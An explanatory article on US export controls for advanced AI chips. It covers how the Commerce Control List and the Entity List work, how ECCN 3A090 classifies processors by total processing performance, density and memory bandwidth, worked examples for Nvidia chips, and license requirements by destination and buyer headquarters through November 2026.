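# US Export Controls on AI Chips and Model Weights: The Commerce Control List and the Entity List

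## How US export controls decide what needs a license

Export controls are laws that restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on commercial items that also have military uses. Since October 2022 it has applied them to the most powerful AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, with China as the main target. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster for its clients, describes the purpose as limiting the ability of companies based in China to get the computing power that frontier AI needs, for both civilian and military uses. BIS emphasizes the military uses, and the examples in its latest major rule, *Addressing Remote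 Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), include more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

BIS uses two lists. The Commerce Control List describes items, such as rifle barrels and chipmaking machines, that need a license for export to some destinations. The Entity List names foreign parties, such as companies and institutes, and most exports to them need a license.

The Commerce Department's authority to control exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also allows it to investigate abroad, check buyers before granting a license and verify shipments afterwards. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Commerce Control List and the Entity List are supplements to these regulations. The State Department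 separately controls weapons exports, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of reactor parts. A company that meets BIS's requirements may still have to comply with another agency's rules.

### What counts as an export

The first step in deciding whether an item needs a license is to establish whether it is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over it. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it now is. Foreign-made goods are also included if controlled US parts or software make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for the most heavily embargoed countries. The foreign direct product rules add some goods that contain no American parts but were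 made in a foreign factory with US technology, software or equipment. Most advanced AI chips come under US law through these rules.

Being subject to the EAR does not by itself create a license requirement. It only means that the rest of the regulations apply.

US export controls do not cover published information and software, or research results that scientists intend to publish. Material counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for instance in an open library, at a conference anyone may attend or on a public website. Some encryption software remains controlled even when published, as do files that a machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. The exclusion for published material is important for AI because many developers post their models for anyone to download.

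An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The item need not move, so putting a server to a new use can count as a transfer even if the server stays in place with the same owner. Goods that only pass through a country count as exports to their final destination.

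The least intuitive of these terms is the deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, the EAR treats that as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting the engineer read the code over someone's shoulder or discussing it aloud is enough. Sharing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, does not count. As of April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted deemed exports from its license requirements for advanced chips and the related technology, so a chip designer could employ Chinese engineers in the United States without a license under those provisions. Sending or storing technology or software abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted to a federal standard from sender to recipient and nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country.

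### The four questions, beginning with the item

Four facts about a transaction decide whether it needs a license: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. A problem with any one of them can trigger a license requirement, even if the other three raise no concern. The Commerce Control List covers the item and, together with rules about countries, the destination. Part 744 of the EAR covers the recipient and the end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that part 744 controls can apply to items that are not on the Commerce Control List.

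Identifying the item means finding its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the five-character code of an entry on the list. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* gives the key to the code:

| Character | General meaning | In 3A090 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | One of ten categories, numbered 0 to 9 | Electronics |
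| A | One of five product groups | Equipment, assemblies and components |
| 0 | Main reason for control | National security series (000 to 099) |
| 9 | Whether other countries share the control | Apparently a US control only |
| 0 | Running number | Separates the entry from its neighbors |

The other product groups are B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, which means know-how such as designs. The technology for making a 3A090 chip therefore has a separate code, 3E001. A computer containing such chips falls under 4A090 because category 4 covers computers. Letters after the code narrow it further. Paragraphs 3A090.a and 3A090.b cover processors with different levels of computing power, and 3A090.c covers a type of fast memory.

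The code is only a rough guide. BIS does not explain the 9 in 3A090, so the table's interpretation is based on the agency's example of 2A290, where a 9 in the same position marks a control that only the United States imposes. The 0 before the 9 is slightly misleading because it indicates national security, while the license requirement for 3A090 falls under regional stability, a separate reason for control that concerns the military balance between countries.

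There are fourteen reasons for control, each with a two-letter abbreviation, including national security (NS), regional stability (RS), missile technology (MT) and anti-terrorism (AT). For most entries, each reason corresponds to a column of the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for each country. An X where the country's row meets the column means that the export needs a license. BIS gives the example of an item bound for Chad under an imaginary entry, 2A000, which is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column, and one X is enough to require a license. The license requirements for chip entries mostly name destinations in the text of the regulations instead of using the chart.

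Items subject to the EAR but not listed on the Commerce Control List are designated EAR99. The eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's continuously updated online edition, puts BB guns and paintball guns in this category, which also includes many ordinary goods. Most can be exported to most countries without a license. BIS can use a temporary series of codes, such as 0A521, for new technologies that it does not want to leave in EAR99 while it decides on a permanent classification. It needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments to place an item there, and the placement lasts a year. If BIS has not extended the temporary code or written a permanent entry by then, the item reverts to EAR99.

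### Destinations, recipients and uses

The EAR sorts countries into groups, and many rules refer to a group instead of naming countries. Groups beginning with A contain partners that get easier treatment. Groups beginning with D contain countries of concern, numbered by type of concern: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, and D:4 for missile technology. Country Group D:5, which matters most for chips, consists of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong. The chip rules usually name Macau alongside D:5.

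A country can belong to several groups at once, and its groups can change. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which made more license exceptions available for shipments there. In February, the Bureau's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5, because the State Department had already taken it off the arms embargo list. Changing a country's group can change how dozens of provisions apply to it, even though none of them names the country.

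License requirements can also depend on the recipient. A chip classified under 3A090.a on the Commerce Control List needs a license for China regardless of the buyer, whereas the Entity List names specific parties that may need a license to receive even EAR99 items such as screws. *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed organizations in six countries in a single rule, it required a license for all items subject to the EAR and set a presumption of denial, with limited exceptions such as food. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 32 parties in one batch, 23 of them under China.

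A sale can also require a license when the buyer isn't on any list. For advanced chips, BIS considers where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If either is headquartered in China, for example, BIS treats the buyer as Chinese, even when the chips are going to a subsidiary in Europe.

The answer to the fourth question, about use, depends on what the exporter knows. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask. The older end-use controls cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. Newer ones cover supercomputers, advanced chipmaking and, since November 2026, data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

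The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which names the items, buyers or uses that need a license. BIS can do this quickly and without issuing a public rule, and the letter binds only the company that receives it. For goods made abroad, only two senior BIS officials, or people acting at their direction, can give this notice, and anyone who gives it orally must ensure that a written notice follows within two working days. Companies that haven't received a letter must still comply with the rest of the regulations.

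### Exceptions and applications

Exporters can sometimes ship an item that requires a license without applying for one by using a license exception, a standing permission with set conditions. Entries on the Commerce Control List show which exceptions may be available. In the Chad example, the exception for shipments of limited value does not cover the $10,000 item because its limit is $5,000, but an exception for certain destinations might. An exporter facing several license requirements needs an exception that covers each of them, and many exceptions are not available for advanced chips.

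Failing that, the exporter applies to BIS. Much then depends on the license review policy, which sets the agency's starting position. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade BIS not to refuse. Case-by-case review has no stated presumption. For items controlled on national security grounds, BIS considers factors such as the quantity, the likely military uses, the end user and whether the buyer could get something comparable elsewhere.

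The Bureau of Industry and Security applies all three policies to certain quantum computers and chipmaking technologies. It presumes approval for close partners, presumes denial for countries in groups D:1 and D:5, and decides case by case for everyone else. If an application for a national security item fits more than one policy, the strictest applies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can loosen or tighten a control by changing its review policy, without changing the license requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license, but they had a better chance of getting one. Some Chinese buyers did not benefit, because BIS kept the presumption of denial for companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau that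 wanted the chips for use elsewhere (Federal Register, 2026).

### One server, four questions

Suppose an American manufacturer sells a server with eight advanced AI chips to a data center in Malaysia in December 2026. The chips meet the definition in 3A090.a, so the server is classified under 4A090.

In November 2026, BIS singled out Malaysia, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, for risk of diversion, meaning that goods sold there may end up somewhere else. The shipment therefore needs a license based on the first two questions alone.

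The data center's operator is a subsidiary of a US cloud company. BIS exempts such buyers from the new license requirement for the five countries as long as the exporter files certain reports. If the operator's ultimate parent were in Beijing, the sale would need a license whether the data center was in Malaysia or anywhere else. The manufacturer also has to check the Entity List, because the exemption does not apply to listed parties.

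Then the manufacturer learns that the operator plans to rent most of the site to a Chinese technology company. The shipment now needs a license if the rented computing power exceeds the threshold BIS set, 12 million units of total processing performance (a measure of chip power), even though the operator's parent is American. Eight chips fall well short of that, but the threshold applies to everything that such customers can use at the data center and at others linked to it, so the seller has to ask about the whole site, not just about its own machine. BIS would review the application case by case.

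If the Chinese tenant arrives a year after the server is delivered, the manufacturer has already finished its part. The owner or operator of the data center, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then get the license.

### The main rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built most of this through a series of interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages, starting on the day of its release and continuing over the following weeks. A revision with the same main title, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), followed a year later. In December 2024, BIS introduced new controls on items and made 140 additions to the Entity List, by the count in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

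US export controls have sometimes been loosened. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That same month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it, and in August 2026 the codified regulations still contained the provisions on model weights. Morrison Foerster says that it was unclear in the interval which parts remained valid. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, so even an official copy of the EAR from that summer is an unreliable guide to current law.

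The November rule also changed BIS's terminology. Under Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". An "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip, and the term doesn't imply superhuman ability. "SI" also stands for "Significant Items", one of the fourteen reasons for control. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

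| Date | Action | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First advanced computing rule | Controls on advanced chips, computers that contain them, and US support for advanced chipmaking in China |
| October 2023 | Revised chip and equipment rules | New chip thresholds, more destinations, headquarters test |
| December 2024 | Chipmaking and memory rules | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, wider reach over foreign-made equipment, 140 Entity List additions |
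| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule; foundry due diligence rule | Worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights; new checks for chip manufacturers |
| May 2025 | Announcement by BIS | No enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Revised license review policy | Case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Control on data centers serving Chinese companies, five added countries, formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule |

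## How AI chips are classified by processing power, density and memory

BIS classifies a processor under paragraph .a of ECCN 3A090, or under .b if it is less powerful, based on its processing power and its processing power per unit of chip area. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory covered by paragraph .c, has a separate test. The thresholds below come from the eCFR text of August 2026. The November 2026 rule changed where the chips need a license, but Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes doesn't include the performance thresholds.

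### Total processing performance

AI models do most of their work by multiplying large grids of numbers. The basic step is a multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Total processing performance (TPP) starts from the number of these steps that a chip could in theory perform each second, and adjusts it for the length of the numbers:

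TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The TPP formula doubles it because the industry conventionally counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Data sheets use the same convention, so in practice an exporter can calculate TPP by multiplying the bit length by the advertised speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second on whole numbers) or TFLOPS (the same for floating-point numbers). A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

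The bit length is in the formula because most AI chips can work about twice as fast on numbers half as long. Without it, a manufacturer could double a chip's score, or halve it, by choosing which format to report. If the formats still give different scores, as they do for some recent chips, BIS uses the highest. Nvidia's B300, for example, is about one and a half times as fast as its predecessor, the B200, on 4-bit numbers but no faster on 16-bit ones, and its TPP is calculated from its 4-bit speed. The formula uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, even if the chip keeps the running total in a longer format.

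If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together. Nvidia's B200, for example, has two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package, and both count toward its score. BIS also assumes that a chip runs at the highest speed its manufacturer claims, although real programs rarely reach that speed.

BIS counts only a chip's ordinary "dense" speed, but Nvidia's data sheets often give a "sparse" speed that is twice as high. Recent Nvidia chips reach the sparse speed by skipping half the multiplications when two of every four numbers in one of the grids are zero. Excluding it seems right, since the chip is leaving out work and developers have to prune a model to fit the pattern before they gain anything. Using the sparse speed to calculate TPP will double the result.

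### Performance density and the thresholds

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area", the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic dies. This area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that chipmakers use in more advanced processes. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
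|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

The density test stops a manufacturer from avoiding the controls by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. A die with a TPP of exactly 4,800 and a density of 5.92 would measure about 811 square millimeters, close to the size of Nvidia's largest dies. If the manufacturer divided it into three chips, each would have a TPP of 1,600, far below 4,800, and a buyer could combine them in a server. But each chip would still have a density of 5.92 and so fall under 3A090.a.2.

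Two gaps remain above a TPP of 1,600. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is outside both paragraphs if its density is below 3.2, and one between 2,400 and 4,800 is outside if its density is below 1.6. The second gap is hard to use because even a chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon. A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimeters in one exposure, so the designer would need at least two very large dies for a modest amount of computing power. Nvidia has used the first gap, which is much easier to use.

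### Ten chips, worked through

The table applies the two formulas to specifications that Nvidia has published or the trade press has reported. Speeds are for dense computation, in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Speed | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | At most 1,716 | At least 21 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
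| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 121 | 1,936 | 295 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| L40 | 181 | 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | 3A090.b |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, with exceptions |
| RTX 4090 D | 294 | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 | Outside, as a gaming chip |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Outside |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Outside |

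The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022 for training and running large models, has more than three times the TPP needed for 3A090.a. The B200, from the later Blackwell generation, has more than seven times the TPP needed. Nvidia hasn't published the area of the B200's two dies, so the table uses the largest size that a chipmaking machine can print, which gives the lowest possible density.

The L4 is a small, low-power card with less than an eighth of the H100's TPP, but it still falls in the stricter paragraph because its die is so small. The L40 has 50% more computing power than the L4 but twice the die area, which puts it in the less strict 3A090.b.

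The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, performs 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second if it keeps the running total in 16 bits, but only 165 trillion if it keeps the total in 32 bits. The lower figure would give a TPP of about 2,640, but BIS requires the highest value, so the card's TPP is 5,285.

A chip that falls outside 3A090 may still be on the Commerce Control List. The H20, for example, meets the much lower thresholds in 3A991.p, which BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Such a chip can be exported to most countries without a license unless a rule about the recipient or the use requires one.

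### Chips for data centers and chips for games

A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centers is outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, it is in 3A090.a, but exporters can use two license exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), if they meet the conditions. The exceptions also apply to chips in 3A090.b, all of which are designed or marketed for data centers.

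The controls do not rely on density alone because they are meant to exclude most consumer electronics. A modern graphics card has a small, dense die, so a test based only on density would cover many gaming products.

Nvidia has designed gaming cards to stay below the TPP threshold of 4,800. The RTX 4090 is above it, so Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. It did the same in the next generation with the RTX 5090 D, which it advertises at 2,375 TOPS. That figure is the sparse speed for 4-bit numbers, so halving it to get the dense speed and multiplying by four gives a TPP of 4,750.

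The test produces some odd results because the same silicon can go into either kind of product. The L40 and the RTX 4090 D use the same die design. The L40 falls under 3A090.b because Nvidia sells it for data centers, while the RTX 4090 D, with about 1.6 times the TPP, falls outside the entry. If Nvidia marketed the RTX 4090 D for data centers, its density of 7.7 would put it in 3A090.a. A buyer can physically put the card in a server, though gaming cards have less memory than their data center equivalents and lack the fast links that join many chips together. Foundries, which make chips for other firms, can't rely on a customer's word alone about the intended market. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a data center chip unless they can show otherwise in one of the permitted ways.

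### Computers, ".z" items, software and technology

Most AI processors are shipped on circuit boards or inside servers, which fall under ECCN 4A090. Paragraph 4A090.a covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one chip meeting the limits of 3A090.a, and 4A090.b does the same for 3A090.b.

4A090 covers a server only if at least one of its chips meets the limits, and the chips' scores are not added together. A server with eight H20s is therefore outside 4A090, even though its combined TPP of almost 19,000 is higher than an H100's. The November 2026 control on data centers, by contrast, counts the total computing power that certain customers can use.

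The computer entry alone would have left a hole. The Commerce Control List has many other entries that might describe a server, and exporters often classify computers by their encryption features, under codes such as 5A992 for common encryption products. BIS's 2022 rule dealt with this by adding a general phrase about any other listed item that met the performance limits of 3A090 or 4A090. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the phrase with new paragraphs, all lettered .z, in nine specific entries:

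| Entries with a .z paragraph | What they normally cover |
|---|---|
| 3A001 | General electronics with military uses |
| 4A003 | High-performance digital computers and equipment that links them |
| 4A004 | Systolic array, neural and optical computers |
| 4A005 | Systems for delivering intrusion software, used in hacking |
| 5A002, 5A004, 5A992 | Encryption products and equipment for defeating encryption |
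| 5D002, 5D992 | Encryption software |

An encrypted server with H100s might therefore be classified as 5A992.z instead of 4A090, but the restrictions for advanced chips still apply. The subdivisions of the .z paragraphs show whether the chip inside meets the .a or .b limits, but their numbering varies between entries. In 4A004 and 4A005, .z.1 corresponds to the .a limits and .z.2 to the .b limits. In 4A003, .z.1.a and .z.2.a both correspond to the .a limits, because the first number separates computers from the equipment that links them. An exporter who assumes that ".z.2" always means the less powerful chips will misclassify some equipment.

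BIS extended the gaming exclusion to computers. If a chip falls outside 3A090 because it is not designed or marketed for data centers and its TPP is below 4,800, a computer containing it isn't a 4A090 or .z item either. An ordinary gaming PC with an RTX 4090 D therefore needs no further analysis under these entries.

Technology and software for making 3A090 chips are classified under 3E001 and 3D001, and those for making 4A090 computers under 4E001 and 4D090. 4D090 covers only software specially designed or modified for the development or production of the computers, so it doesn't cover the programs a customer uses to train or run a model on a finished machine.

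### Why BIS stopped testing the speed of connections

The original 3A090, from October 2022, had no density test. It applied only to chips that reached 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was included because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and these chips constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links are slow, the processors spend more time waiting.

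The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by making a chip that failed either one. Reducing the connection speed sacrificed much less performance than reducing the processing power. Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and links that ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which had the same processing power but links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800 from the H100 by cutting the links from 900 to 400. Chinese companies could therefore legally buy chips with nearly all the AI processing power of the ones BIS had just restricted.

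The slower links were a handicap, but engineers could work around much of it by arranging training so that chips sent each other less data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023, BIS dropped connection speed from the test, as the National Law Review reported, and introduced the present thresholds. The A800 and H800 then fell under 3A090.a along with the A100 and H100. Nvidia had to reduce its chips' processing power to stay below the new thresholds, and its next designs were only slightly below them. The L2's density of 5.2 would put it in 3A090.b, but its TPP of 1,544 is just under the minimum of 1,600. The L20's TPP is well above 1,600, but its density of 3.14 is just under the 3.2 threshold.

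The H20 is the most important of these designs. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold, and the large die it shares with the H100 keeps its density to 2.9. If the die were smaller than about 740 square millimeters, the same TPP would give a density of at least 3.2 and put the chip in 3A090.b. The H20 would also fall in that category if sparse speed counted, because its TPP would double to about 4,740.

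Nvidia did not cut the H20's performance on measures for which BIS had no threshold. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but its links run at 900 gigabytes per second, the speed that Nvidia had to reduce for the H800. Its memory is also faster than the H100's and larger, at 96 gigabytes compared with 80.

### The control on high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. A stack can deliver data much faster than ordinary memory of the same size, and nearly all the leading AI processors use several. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added HBM to the Commerce Control List. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, restricts a part that Chinese companies need to build their own AI chips.

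The test is "memory bandwidth density," which is the memory's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the package or stack in square millimeters. The paragraph covers any memory with a density above 2. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, can deliver about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimeters, a density of nearly 7. A typical memory chip for a graphics card delivers 64 gigabytes per second from a 168-square-millimeter package, a density of about 0.4. Because both densities are far from the threshold, BIS can separate the two kinds of memory without relying on their names, and the paragraph applies whether or not a product follows the industry's official HBM standards.

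Paragraph .c doesn't cover memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS classifies such a package as a processor, based on its TPP and density. The exclusion makes sense for the H100, which 3A090.a already covers. But it also meant that Chinese companies, which needed a license to buy HBM3 stacks separately, could buy them without one as part of Nvidia's H20 until BIS required a license for that chip in April 2025.

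BIS has also kept the memory test separate from the rest of the system. A server doesn't become a .z item because it contains HBM, and the November 2026 control on data centers leaves out 3A090.c.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP is a reasonable measure of a chip's value for training. During training, a chip processes large batches of data and does many calculations with each number it reads from memory, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast training runs. Measured by TPP, a buyer would need six or seven H20s to replace one H100.

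Running a finished model, called inference, can be limited by memory speed rather than processing power. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it uses each weight in only about two operations. If the chip is serving one user, it may spend most of its time waiting for data from memory.

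A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100's memory delivers about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so the chip can read the whole model about 48 times a second, which limits it to about 48 tokens per second for a single user. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 57. The H20 is therefore about a fifth faster, despite having only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. The H20's arithmetic units could process more than 2,000 tokens per second, so most of the H100's extra computing power is idle for this purpose.

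The H20's advantage shrinks as the number of users grows. A chip can read the weights once and use them for many users' answers at the same time. This technique, called batching, increases the arithmetic without increasing the reading of weights. For the same model, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous answers, and the H100 at about 295. The two chips produce tokens at the same rate at about 44 simultaneous answers. With 300 users, the H100 is nearly seven times as fast, which is close to the ratio of the two chips' TPP.

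That calculation leaves out the stored data about each user's conversation, which the chip also has to read. This data grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users, so memory remains the limit for longer than the simple figures suggest, which favors the H20. The calculation also leaves out the processing of the user's question before the answer begins, which is mostly arithmetic and favors the H100. The H20 is best suited to long answers for moderate numbers of users. Such work has become more important since the H20's release, because models that reason at length before answering produce far more tokens, and some training methods now require a model to generate many trial answers.

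In January 2025 John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House committee on competition with China, asked the White House to consider controlling the H20 and similarly advanced chips. BIS imposed such controls three months later without changing 3A090. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government told the company that it needed a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of them. The Financial Times reported that Intel told its Chinese customers the limits were 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for connections and 1,700 for the two together. A chip that reached any one of these limits needed a license, so a manufacturer could no longer avoid the requirement by reducing a single feature, as Nvidia had done with the A800.

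The best-known objection came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that restricting chips such as the H20 would give the Chinese market to Huawei and other local suppliers. This is an argument against stricter controls in general, including a lower TPP threshold, so it doesn't show that bandwidth is a poor measure.

A bandwidth limit can also reach products that the data center test was meant to leave alone, because fast memory isn't confined to AI chips. The RTX 5090 D, which Nvidia designed to stay under the TPP limit for gaming cards, has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second, above the limit that Intel reportedly described. In August 2025 Nvidia released a second version for China with a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second. Manufacturers can therefore design around a bandwidth limit as they did around the others, but this redesign reduced the feature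 that matters for inference, whereas the A800 kept all of the A100's processing power.

BIS has since put a memory limit into a published rule. The limit affects how BIS reviews license applications, but 3A090 still classifies processors without regard to their memory. Under the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register, a chip for China or Macau can get case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The law firm Pillsbury explains total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between the processor and its memory. The policy names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is much closer to the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

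## Which destinations need a license and how applications are decided

Advanced AI chips, and servers that contain them, need a license for any destination in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, for Macau, and for five countries that BIS added on November 19, 2026: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. For most other places, including Japan and nearly all of Europe, the destination alone does not trigger a license requirement, but the buyer's parent company or customers may trigger one.

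BIS first used the three country groups for chips in October 2023. Its original chip rule, issued a year earlier, focused on China, and BIS widened it because chips sold to other countries could be sent on to China. D:1 has long included Central Asian states such as Kazakhstan, and D:4 has long included much of the Middle East. BIS exempted countries that also belonged to the partner groups A:5 or A:6, such as Israel. The AI Diffusion Rule then replaced the country-group requirement with a worldwide one, and BIS restored the earlier requirement in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster report. The restored requirement seems to leave out the United Arab Emirates, a major buyer of AI chips, because BIS had moved it from D:4 to A:5 in July.

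The Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that if a government tolerates evasion of the new rule, the bureau may restrict imports from that country, require licenses for more chips or downgrade the country's status in the export control system. Some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had a 30-day grace period.

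US companies are excluded from the five-country requirement. A sale needs no license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips reports the sale to BIS. The exclusion does not apply to destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5. An American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license but needs one for Pakistan, which is in D:4. The table shows how the rules depend on the chips' destination and the buyer's headquarters, assuming the buyer is not on the Entity List and does not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

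| Headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent | Location of the data center | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Japan | No |
| United States | Malaysia | No, if the seller reports the sale |
| United States | Pakistan | Yes |
| France | Malaysia | Yes |
| Malaysia | France | No |
| China | France | Yes |

A Malaysian company can put chips in France without a license, but a French company needs one to put them in Malaysia. BIS is worried about chips going missing from particular places, and it has treated American ownership, but not French ownership, as a safeguard. Excluding American-owned companies from the license requirement also gives American cloud companies an advantage over European and local competitors in Southeast Asia.

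### The headquarters test

The license requirement in the last row of the table depends on the buyer's nationality. It applies to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg trace it to the October 2023 rule. Without it, a Chinese company could have set up a subsidiary in a country with no license requirement, and the subsidiary could have bought the chips there and run them for its parent.

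The test covers the whole chain of ownership. If a company in Beijing owns a holding company in the Cayman Islands that owns a data center operator in Ireland, the operator counts as Chinese.

For about a year it was unclear whether the headquarters test was still in force. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 license requirement into a worldwide one, so when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a seller could argue that the test had lapsed too. BIS rejected that reading in guidance dated May 31, 2026. Scott Wise, in an article for the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the guidance confirmed that the 2023 requirement remained fully in force, wherever the Chinese-owned company was located. BIS presented this as a clarification of existing law, so a company that had sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary abroad during that year could not assume the sale had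 been legal.

### The country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was BIS's most ambitious attempt to decide where AI computing power should be located. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe two aims: to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors, and to give countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to the best American models and large clusters of chips. The rule required a license to export the most powerful chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement depending on the country. Nearly everyone who discussed the rule called the resulting groups of countries "tiers", although the rule did not use that word.

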